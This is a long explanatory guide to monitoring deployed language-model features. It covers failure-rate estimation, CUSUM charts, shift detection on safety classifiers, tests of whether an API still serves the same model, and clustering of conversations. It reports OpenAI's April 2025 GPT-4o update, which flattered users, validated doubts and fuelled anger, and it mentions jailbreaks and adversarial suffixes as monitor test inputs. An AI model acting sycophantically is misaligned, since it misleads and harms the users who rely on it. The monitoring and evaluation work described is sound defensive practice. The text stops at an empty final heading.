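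- **Offline tests.** These ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good.
- **Expert testing.** Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says that none of this testing explicitly flagged sycophancy.
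- **Safety tests.** These could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.
- **A/B tests.** A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process.

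The A/B test could not fill this gap. It compared ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. The update had also trained the model on ratings, so the test partly checked whether that training had worked and provided little independent evidence that the replies were good for users.

OpenAI weighed these favourable numbers against the testers' unease and chose to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, calling it "too sycophantic and annoying". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the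 episode.

Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm while they prepared a rollback. On Monday 28 April they began returning all users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

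The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that the new version was too sycophantic. Managers reportedly approved the launch anyway because users in the A/B test had come back more often. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

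This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company has its own records but also has an interest in how the decision looks, while the newspaper's account depends on people's memories. In both accounts, experienced testers had doubts and the company gave more weight to the A/B results.

The rollback did not entirely remove the sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the restored March version had problems with it too, which is consistent with the emails OpenAI's leaders received that month. An earlier version may be safer than a faulty update, but the operator should run any newly written test on it as well.

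### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' judgement and an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, for some updates, an "alpha" stage in which volunteers try the model first. Volunteers are probably keener on the product than most users, so their reactions need the same caution as other ratings.

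OpenAI also promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes contained little detail. Detailed release notes help outsiders connect a change in behaviour with its cause.

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant progress in reducing it, and the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the figures. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. Measuring sycophancy in A/B tests is the more significant change, because the A/B test of April 2025 had no signal that tracked it in enough detail.

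According to the same commentary, the reduction is welcome, but a model trained to avoid obvious flattery may learn a subtler kind that users don't notice. A test built from known examples of flattery could then show an improvement even though the model still flatters users.

In October 2025 OpenAI released another update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. The company also added tests that use judge models, including a test for emotional reliance, which its researchers had been studying before the April launch.

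Outsiders can do little to check these claims. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, observes that, apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, there is little clarity about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. It also cites legal filings that describe the testing in the GPT-5 system card as badly inadequate. The reported improvements are plausible, but they rest on the company's own data and definitions.

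### What practitioners find hard

NIST's report suggests that many organisations have trouble with the same tasks. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. They worked from notes and did not count how many organisations had each problem, so the report is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

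Participants said that logs are hard to assemble when the parts of a system run in different places. The shop's search, model and order system may each keep their own records. Unless they all store the same conversation ID, nobody can reconstruct why the chat promised sixty days.

Participants also lacked reliable labels to compare replies with. Labels from live use are often late, expensive or missing. Without reliable labels, participants struggled to define normal performance, decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review, and tell when a model had become out of date.

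Staff also cannot review conversations as fast as a popular feature produces them, and vendors add functions before their customers have worked out how to monitor them. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor. Participants complained that monitoring is expensive and that customers may not want to pay for it.

Human interaction with AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. Participants wanted to know how users change their behaviour over time and how to detect sycophancy in live use. They also wanted to know who the users are, because a feature used by children needs different safeguards from one used by doctors, but finding this out can conflict with privacy.

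Some organisations had no plan for using what they found. One participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly, and others asked who was responsible for fixing it and who had the authority to act. OpenAI faced a similar problem in April 2025, when its testers had doubts but it had no rule for weighing them against good test results. Before each release, the shop could write down which findings will stop the rollout and name the person who can stop it, even when the only evidence is an experienced tester's view that the replies seem wrong.

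## Estimating a failure rate and noticing when it changes

To decide whether a feature needs attention, an operator has to know how often it fails and whether that rate has changed. The operator can't read either directly from the number of flags a detector raises, because some flags are false and some failures go unflagged. The number can also rise just because customers start asking different questions.

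### Choosing which replies to check

The operator of a busy feature usually checks only a sample of replies, because judge models cost money to run and staff may have time to label only a few hundred replies a week.

Random sampling gives every reply the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all replies. One day's sample gives only a rough estimate. If a detector checks 200 replies a day and flags 5% of them in the long run, it will flag 10 a day on average, but any number from 4 to 16 is normal. Replies in the same conversation also tend to share mistakes, so 200 replies from 200 conversations give a better estimate than 200 replies from ten.

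The drawback of random sampling is that staff spend most of their time on routine replies. In risk-weighted sampling, the operator checks a larger share of the replies where a mistake would do most harm, then corrects for the imbalance by weighting each result. The weight is 1 divided by the reply's chance of selection. Suppose the shop's staff label 400 replies in a week, half of them about refunds:

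| Subject | Replies that week | Checked | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 200 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 14 | 150 |

The staff found errors in 3.5% of the replies they checked, but the weighted estimate for the whole feature is 1.5%. A random sample would have included only about 40 refund replies, so their estimate for refunds is much better than it would have given. But their estimate for the other replies is less precise, and finding one more error among those would add 45 errors to the estimated total.

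The software should log each reply's chance of being selected, because the weights depend on it. Every kind of reply also needs some chance of being selected. If the shop checked only replies about refunds, a fault in its replies about delivery could go unnoticed for months.

### Correcting the flag rate for the detector's errors

The flag rate q combines the failures that the detector catches with the sound replies that it wrongly flags. If p is the true failure rate and FPR is the false positive rate, then:

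q = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Suppose the detector flags 5% of replies, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. The true failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. In 10,000 replies there would be about 260 failures. The detector would flag 208 of them and miss 52. It would also flag 292 sound replies, so about 42% of its 500 flags would be actual failures.

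The accuracy of the result depends on how accurately the two error rates were measured. Suppose the shop measured them on 50 failures and 950 sound replies, then ran the detector on 6,000 replies in a month. A 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 1.0% to 4.2%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so labelling more sound replies would narrow the interval more than running the detector on more traffic.

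An increase in the false positive rate can look like a surge in failures. Suppose an update to the judge model raises it from 3% to 5% while the chat stays the same. The flag rate climbs to 6.9%. If the shop still uses 3% in the formula, its estimated failure rate rises from 2.6% to 5.1%.

Reading some of the flagged replies can show which has happened. About 30% of the flags will be real if the detector has become worse, and about 59% if failures have doubled. In a batch of 50 flags, that is about 15 real failures compared with about 30.

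### Measured detector errors in a study of financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, report both error rates for their own detectors. They were studying whether further training on financial text made a model with 7 billion parameters invent figures when it summarised company reports. Their detectors were programs that searched each summary for certain patterns and looked for a match in the source. To test these programs, two people labelled summaries from several models on a validation set of only 50 items:

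| Type of invented claim | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amount with a currency | 13.0% (7 of 54) | 98.9% (87 of 88) |
| Amount without a currency | 3.8% (2 of 53) | 53.4% (39 of 73) |
| Trend without a number, such as rising revenue | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 54.3% (19 of 35) |

These figures leave out every summary that the two people disagreed on. Those were probably the hardest cases, so the detectors may do worse in practice.

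Li and Liu report flag rates without correcting them, and the correction can be large. The second detector flagged 34.6% of the summaries from a model with extra training on financial language, for which the formula gives a true rate of 62%. But with only 73 labelled failures, the detector's recall could plausibly be between 42% and 64%, which would put the true rate between 51% and 80%.

For the original model, the correction breaks down. The first detector flagged 5.4% of its summaries, which is less than the detector's false positive rate of 13.0%, so the formula gives a failure rate of about −9%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the flag rate as 5.8%, and its counts imply 6.3%, but the result is negative with any of these.)

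The likely reason is that the validation set had a different mix of material from the full test. In six of the seven false positives, the original model had correctly copied amounts from real company filings. Filings with such amounts made up 26% of the validation set but only 17% of the full test, so the measured false positive rate was too high for the full test. An operator that gets a negative estimate should measure the error rates again on a random sample of the feature's own replies, rather than just round the estimate up to zero.

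### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the evidence from one day to the next, so it can help the shop detect a run of slightly bad days. An alarm that goes off only when one day's flags exceed a fixed number would miss such a run. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the chart in a 1954 paper.

The operator first chooses two flag rates, the normal one and a higher one that it wants to detect. Suppose these are 5% and 8%. Each check then changes a running total S by the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at the higher rate than at the normal one:

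- A flag adds log(0.08/0.05) = 0.470.
- A reply without a flag adds log(0.92/0.95) = −0.032.

If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero, so that months of good results cannot hide a new problem. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

S ← max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio), with an alarm if S ≥ h

On an average day with 200 checks and a 5% flag rate, ten flags add 4.7 and the other 190 replies subtract 6.1, so the total usually stays near zero. At an 8% flag rate, sixteen flags add 7.5 and the other 184 replies subtract 5.9, so the total rises by about 1.6 a day.

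A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Two approximate formulas give the trade-off, where p₀ is the normal flag rate and p₁ is the higher one:

checks between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / K₀

checks needed for detection ≈ (h + e^−h − 1) / K₁

K₀ = p₀ log(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

K₁ = p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

K₀ is the average amount by which each check lowers the total at the normal rate, before any resets, and K₁ is the average amount by which each check raises it at the higher rate. Here K₀ is about 0.00698 and K₁ about 0.00808. Dividing the results by 200 converts them to days. The table compares two CUSUM thresholds with two rules that look at each day separately:

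| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---:|---:|
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 102 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 2,100 | 4.3 |
| At least 18 flags in one day | 83 | 3.0 |
| At least 22 flags in one day | 2,100 | 12 |

If the shop can tolerate frequent false alarms, the two methods perform similarly. If it wants only one every several years, CUSUM detects the rise in about a third of the time the other method takes. This difference matters to a company with forty features, which at h = 5 would have a false alarm on one of them every two or three days.

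The CUSUM figures ignore overshoot. Each flag raises the total by 0.470, so the total usually jumps past h instead of landing on it. The real times are therefore somewhat longer in both columns. The formulas also assume the checks are independent. If one outdated help page causes a cluster of flags, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

A chart designed to detect a rise to 8% may miss a smaller one. The total still tends to fall when the flag rate is below about 6.4%, so a lasting rise to 6% could go undetected for a long time. An operator who wants to detect such a rise can set p₁ to 6% and accept a longer wait.

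### Watching the whole range of scores

A CUSUM chart of flags records only whether each score crossed the detector's threshold. A monitor can instead compare all the recent scores with an earlier set, which may reveal a change before many scores have crossed the threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four safety classifiers, which score prompts for harmful content.

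Leong's monitor kept the latest 100 or 200 scores and compared them with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

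The main experiment had 800 settings, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions. In each, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Leong counted a detection as validated only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change.

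The monitor passed in 694 settings, or 86.8%. All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 were false alarms and not missed changes. In 68 of them the alarm came too early, and in 45 the matching stream also set one off (seven had both problems). With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Delays varied a good deal between classifiers:

| Classifier | False alarm rate | Shortest average delay (prompts) | Longest average delay (prompts) |
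|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 24.8, jailbreaks | 34.6, paraphrases |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.9, adversarial suffixes | 93.9, Singlish |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 27.6, jailbreaks | 85.6, paraphrases |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 23.5, jailbreaks | 36.5, adversarial suffixes |

Adversarial suffixes are strings of text that a program has optimised to fool a classifier. They were the hardest change to detect with DeBERTa and the easiest with Llama Guard, so an operator cannot assume that delays measured with one detector apply to another.

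The false alarm rates are for streams of only 500 prompts, which a feature with 200 checks a day would reach in two and a half days. The true rates may also be higher, because the streams Leong used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to measure the false alarms.

A delay of 40 prompts is under five hours at 200 checks a day, but these changes were unusually easy to detect because the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The experiment measured how quickly the monitor detected a change in scores. It did not test whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

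Leong simulated subtler changes by mixing a small share of harmful prompts into ordinary traffic. When harmful prompts made up 12% of the stream, CUSUM detected every case, after 88 prompts on average. The KS monitor detected 55% of cases and took 1,421 prompts. The scores came from an artificial distribution, so these figures are better evidence for combining the two methods than for the delays an operator should expect.

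### When customers' questions change

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong ran the KS monitor on a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. In two runs of the same experiment with CUSUM, the false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one and only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong did not find the reason for the difference, so an operator should test CUSUM on its own mixed traffic before relying on it.

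Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar problem with detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model, although neither the detector nor the models had changed.

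The shop could see the same effect after Christmas. Suppose its detector flags 12% of replies about returns and 2% of all others. In December, 30% of questions are about returns, so the overall flag rate is 5%. In January, the share of questions about returns doubles to 60%, and the flag rate rises to 8%, the change the CUSUM chart was set up to detect. The chart would probably raise an alarm within days, even though the chat answers each kind of question as well as before.

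The operator can remove this effect by weighting January's results to match December's mix of subjects:

0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 5%

The shop could also keep a separate chart for each subject. Neither method accounts for changes in the questions within a subject. In January, for example, more customers may ask about returning opened gifts, which the help pages may cover poorly. The shop would still need to fix those answers, even though the fault isn't new.

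### Running the same test prompts every day

With fixed test prompts, changes in customers' questions can't affect the measured failure rate. The shop might write 50 questions with known answers and send each one through the chat four times a day. The 200 daily results can go into their own CUSUM chart. Repeating each question helps average out the randomness in the model's replies.

The set should include some questions that the chat sometimes gets wrong, since it may still answer very easy ones correctly after it has become worse. It should also include long recorded conversations, to catch persona drift. When the shop changes its returns policy, someone has to update the expected answers, or correct replies about returns will count as failures.

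Test prompts have to take the same route as customers' messages, and even then they can miss a fault that affects few servers. At its initial rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would have affected fewer than two of the shop's 200 daily tests. The error also tended to hit the same users repeatedly, so a test program could have kept reaching a healthy server.

Cost is another constraint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that for one important feature, but might hesitate to pay it for every feature and every model it rents.

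To rule out a change in the detector, the operator can also keep a set of old replies and score them again each week. Together, the comparisons narrow down the cause:

| What the operator compares | What stays the same | What could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| New scores for stored replies | Questions and replies | The detector |
| New replies to fixed prompts | Questions | The model, instructions, documents, servers or detector |
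| Replies to customers | Nothing | Any of these, or the customers' questions |

If the first two comparisons are steady and only the live flag rate rises, customers are probably asking different questions. If the fixed prompts also produce worse results, and the shop has not edited its instructions or help pages, the model provider may have changed something.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

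An operator that rents a model can test for such a change directly. The provider may have retrained the model or compressed it to save money (quantization). Either can alter the replies while the model's name stays the same.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical comparison between answers the operator collects today and answers to the same fixed set of prompts from an earlier date. Because a model's replies vary, the two sets will differ even if the model is unchanged, so the method tests whether they differ more than chance would explain.

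In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates a distance between the old and new sets:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old answers to the same prompt match at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to 0.

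To judge whether 12 is unusually large, the program can combine the old and new answers, split them at random into two sets, and calculate the distance again. It repeats this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the program reports a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with about ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, in about three out of four trials. It detected the replacement of a model with one from a different family in every trial.

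They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had published. Some differed about as much as a different model's answers would. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded one of the audited providers, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

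A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper test for services that reveal the model's token probabilities. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities for up to 20 of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in changing batches. The program therefore averages several results for each token and compares the averages from two periods:

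S = average over tokens of |old mean log probability − new mean log probability|

They compared three tests on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training. The yearly costs assume hourly tests at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
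| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original evaluation, probably because many of the alterations were so small.

For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues ran their test every hour on 189 services from ten providers. With a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, each service would have produced about one false alarm a day, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those said it made changes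 regularly.

The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Because it tests only the first token, it can miss a change that affects only later ones. It also cannot show which of the model, software or hardware has changed, or whether customers would notice. One suspected change was probably a difference in how the service displayed its tokens.

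*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also studies tests that use few tokens. They are meant to let customers without special access to the model detect retraining, quantization and edits to a system prompt, with few false alarms and few missed changes.

The shop could sensibly run the cheapest available test every hour and send the fixed test prompts immediately after an alarm. If the replies to those prompts are as good as before, the shop can record the date and carry on. The hourly test sends the letter "x" to the provider without the shop's system prompt or help pages, so it would not detect a mistake in either, and the shop still needs the daily test prompts.

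## Monitoring many features at once and tracing a shared cause

Suppose the shop belongs to a retail group that runs forty language-model features, ten of them for the shop. Forty charts raise more false alarms than one, and a fault in a shared model or server can set off several charts in the same week. The group's engineers need to know what the features have in common so they can tell a shared fault from false alarms that coincide.

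### An inventory of features

An inventory has one row for each deployment, because the same feature may use a different model or prompt in another country. Here are six invented rows:

| Feature | Model | Prompt | Data source | Server group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns chat | chat-large-0914 | prompt-37 | Help pages | Europe B |
| Gift finder | chat-small-0801 | prompt-14 | Product pages | Europe B |
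| Order emails | chat-large-0914 | prompt-8 | Order system | Europe B |
| Size advice | chat-small-0801 | prompt-21 | Product pages | Europe B |
| Delivery chat | chat-large-0914 | prompt-12 | Order system | Europe A |
| Review summaries | chat-small-0801 | prompt-5 | Customer reviews | Europe A |

The request log records the same details for individual replies, but an engineer would have to search it feature by feature to find which deployments use chat-large-0914. The inventory should also keep old values and their dates, so she can list everything that changed in the week before an alarm.

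Past incidents suggest more columns for the inventory. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three makes of chip. Claude's faults in 2025 affected only some of these combinations, so the inventory should record the platform and chip. Faults in Anthropic's coding tool in 2026 depended on a default setting and on how the software trimmed old conversations, so the inventory should also include the default settings and the version of the surrounding software. It should also name the detector and its version, because an update to one judge model can raise the flag rate of every feature it grades.

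Operators that rent a model cannot always record why its replies change. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with undisclosed restrictions on some requests about language-model research. These restrictions could change a reply without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them after two days, on 10 June 2026, and said it would tell users about such restrictions in future. A customer could have recorded the date the replies changed but not the cause.

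### False alarms across forty features

The CUSUM chart adds up evidence from one check to the next. With 200 checks a day and a threshold of h = 5, it raises a false alarm on a single feature about every 102 days. Statisticians call this interval the average run length, which the statistical software maker SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals a problem. Monitoring forty features would produce a false alarm about every 2.5 days (102/40). Raising the threshold to h = 8 lengthens the interval to about 2,100 days per feature, or 53 days for all forty.

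The higher threshold delays detection of a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 8% by less than two days, from 2.5 to 4.3. The interval between false alarms grows roughly as e^h, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. This makes it fairly cheap to add features. The table gives the threshold that keeps false alarms 102 days apart for the whole company, using the same approximate formulas as before:

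| Features | Threshold h | Days to detect a rise to 8% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 11.0 | 6.2 |

A high threshold also makes simultaneous alarms informative. If the forty charts were independent and nothing was wrong, two or more would raise alarms in the same week about once every 2.4 years at h = 8, compared with three weeks out of four at h = 5. An engineer who sees two alarms in a week at h = 8 should check the inventory for something the affected features share, starting with the detector.

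### Choosing which features to investigate

The group may also want a weekly review that compares all its features at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the share of false alarms among the features the review flags.

It starts with a p-value for each feature, the chance of at least this many flags if the feature were behaving normally. For a feature that normally has 5% of its replies flagged, 18 flags in 200 checks have a p-value of 0.012, and 22 flags have one of 0.0005. The engineer then takes three steps:

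1. Rank the m features from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give the feature at rank k a limit of k × q / m, where q is the share of false alarms she will accept.
3. Find the lowest-placed feature whose p-value is within its limit, and investigate that feature and every one above it.

Here are the shop's ten features in an invented week, with q = 10%:

| Rank | Feature | p-value | Limit |
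|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Returns chat | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Gift finder | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Order emails | 0.033 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Size advice | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Delivery chat | 0.090 | 0.05 |
| 6–10 | Five others | 0.24 or more | 0.06–0.10 |

Size advice is the lowest-ranked feature whose p-value is within its limit, so the engineer investigates the top four features. These include order emails, even though their p-value is slightly above its limit.

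Investigating every feature with a p-value below 0.10 would have added the delivery chat. Across the group, that rule would flag about four healthy features every week. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.10 by the number of features, would have flagged only the returns chat.

Over many weeks, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average share of alarms that are false at or below 10% if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. In a week when every feature is healthy, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 10%.

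According to the inventory, all four features with alarms run on server group Europe B. Suppose that none of the other six do. The four use two models, four prompts and three data sources between them. If four alarms fell at random across ten features, they would land on exactly these four once in 210 cases. But an engineer who compares many columns of the inventory will find some matches by chance, so she still has to test the servers.

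### Features with little traffic

A small feature may produce too few checks for either method. Suppose the gift-card chat has 20 checks in a week and 3 flags. Its flag rate is 15%, but two more or two fewer flags would make it 25% or 5%. The operator can steady the estimate by combining it with the average rate of similar features:

combined rate = (flags + M × group rate) / (checks + M)

M is the number of checks that the group's rate counts for. With a group rate of 5% and M = 100, the estimate for a feature with 3 flags in 20 checks is (3 + 5) / (20 + 100), or 6.7%. A busy feature with 300 flags in 2,000 checks also has a flag rate of 15%, but its combined rate is 14.5% because its own data outweigh the group's.

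M should be small if healthy features differ a lot and large if they are similar. A value of 100 suits features whose true flag rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The drawback is that a small feature with a real fault will look nearly normal for longer. For a feature where a mistake could injure someone, staff should read every flagged reply instead of waiting for the estimate to rise.

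Adding up the results of several small features can reveal a fault they share. Suppose ten features use the same model and each gets 20 checks a week. If an update doubles their flag rate from 5% to 10%, each feature goes from an average of one flag a week to two. That is hard to notice in a single feature, because a healthy one gets two or more flags in 26% of weeks. Across all ten, the average rises from 10 flags to 20 in 200 checks, and healthy features would produce 20 or more only about once in 375 weeks. The inventory shows which features to add together.

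### Finding failures that nobody listed

All these methods count failures that somebody has already described. To find others, an operator can group similar conversations and look for unexpected groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do this without having staff read the conversations:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, called a facet, such as the task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
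2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings that lie close together.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Staff browse the hierarchy on a kind of map, which they can colour by measures such as the share of refusals.

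Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Anthropic used Clio in October 2024 after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because its testers could not foresee every problem. It also used Clio to find weaknesses in its safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share the classifiers flagged with a language model's rating of how concerning the conversations were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found false alarms on job applications and on the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The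 shop could compare its claim checker with a judge model in the same way.

The choice of facet affects how easily the shop can find faults. If it groups conversations by topic, right and wrong answers about returns will be in the same group. A facet such as "What did the assistant do that the customer objected to?" would be more likely to separate them.

Such questions are hard to word well. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams put their own questions to the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. An operator should therefore test its questions on a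 small sample from its own feature that staff are allowed to read.

Staff also have to decide which incidents belong together. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode as all the incidents that one concrete safeguard would detect or prevent. If one outdated help page leads to chat replies offering both sixty days and free postage, a check on the page's date would prevent both errors, so they count as one failure mode. An invented parcel number needs a different safeguard, so it counts separately.

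Clio is of little use for finding rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot pick out a single extreme case, and its minimum group size removes small clusters. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum size and the privacy check on descriptions, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. An operator looking for a fault that has affected eight customers would also have to choose between privacy and detail.

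Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's descriptions can leak private details even with the full set of protections. They tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats. An outside audit during Anthropic's 2026 programme identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider a sufficiently capable attacker.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, sought a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and M the system that produces the descriptions. For every possible set of outputs E:

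P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in E) + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes what the system is likely to publish. Urania achieves this by using a private grouping method, adding random noise to group sizes and keyword counts, and writing each description only from the most frequent keywords. The guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for a customer who has had many. The keywords come from a prepared list, which may have no suitable word for a new kind of failure.

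### How an average hides a fault

Even when complaints suggest a fault, the overall failure rate may barely change. Suppose 5% of a feature's replies normally fail, and a routing error sends 0.8% of requests to servers where 25% fail. The overall rate is then 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25%, or 5.16%. The operator would have to check about 74,000 random replies for that increase to equal two standard errors. If the error spreads to 16% of requests, the rate reaches 8.2%, and the CUSUM chart would probably raise an alarm within days.

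Checking 20 replies from the faulty servers alone would give five flags on average instead of one, a difference that is easy to notice. But a random sample of all replies would need 2,500 to include 20 from those servers. The operator can collect those 20 sooner by checking a fixed number of replies from every server group each day.

The share of users affected can also be much larger than the share of requests affected. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to a faulty server, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of reaching one at least once. If follow-up messages return to the same server, fewer users reach a faulty one, but those who do are likely to get several bad replies. The operator should therefore chart the share of users with at least one failure and the number of failures per affected user, alongside the overall failure rate.

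### Three overlapping faults in Claude, 2025

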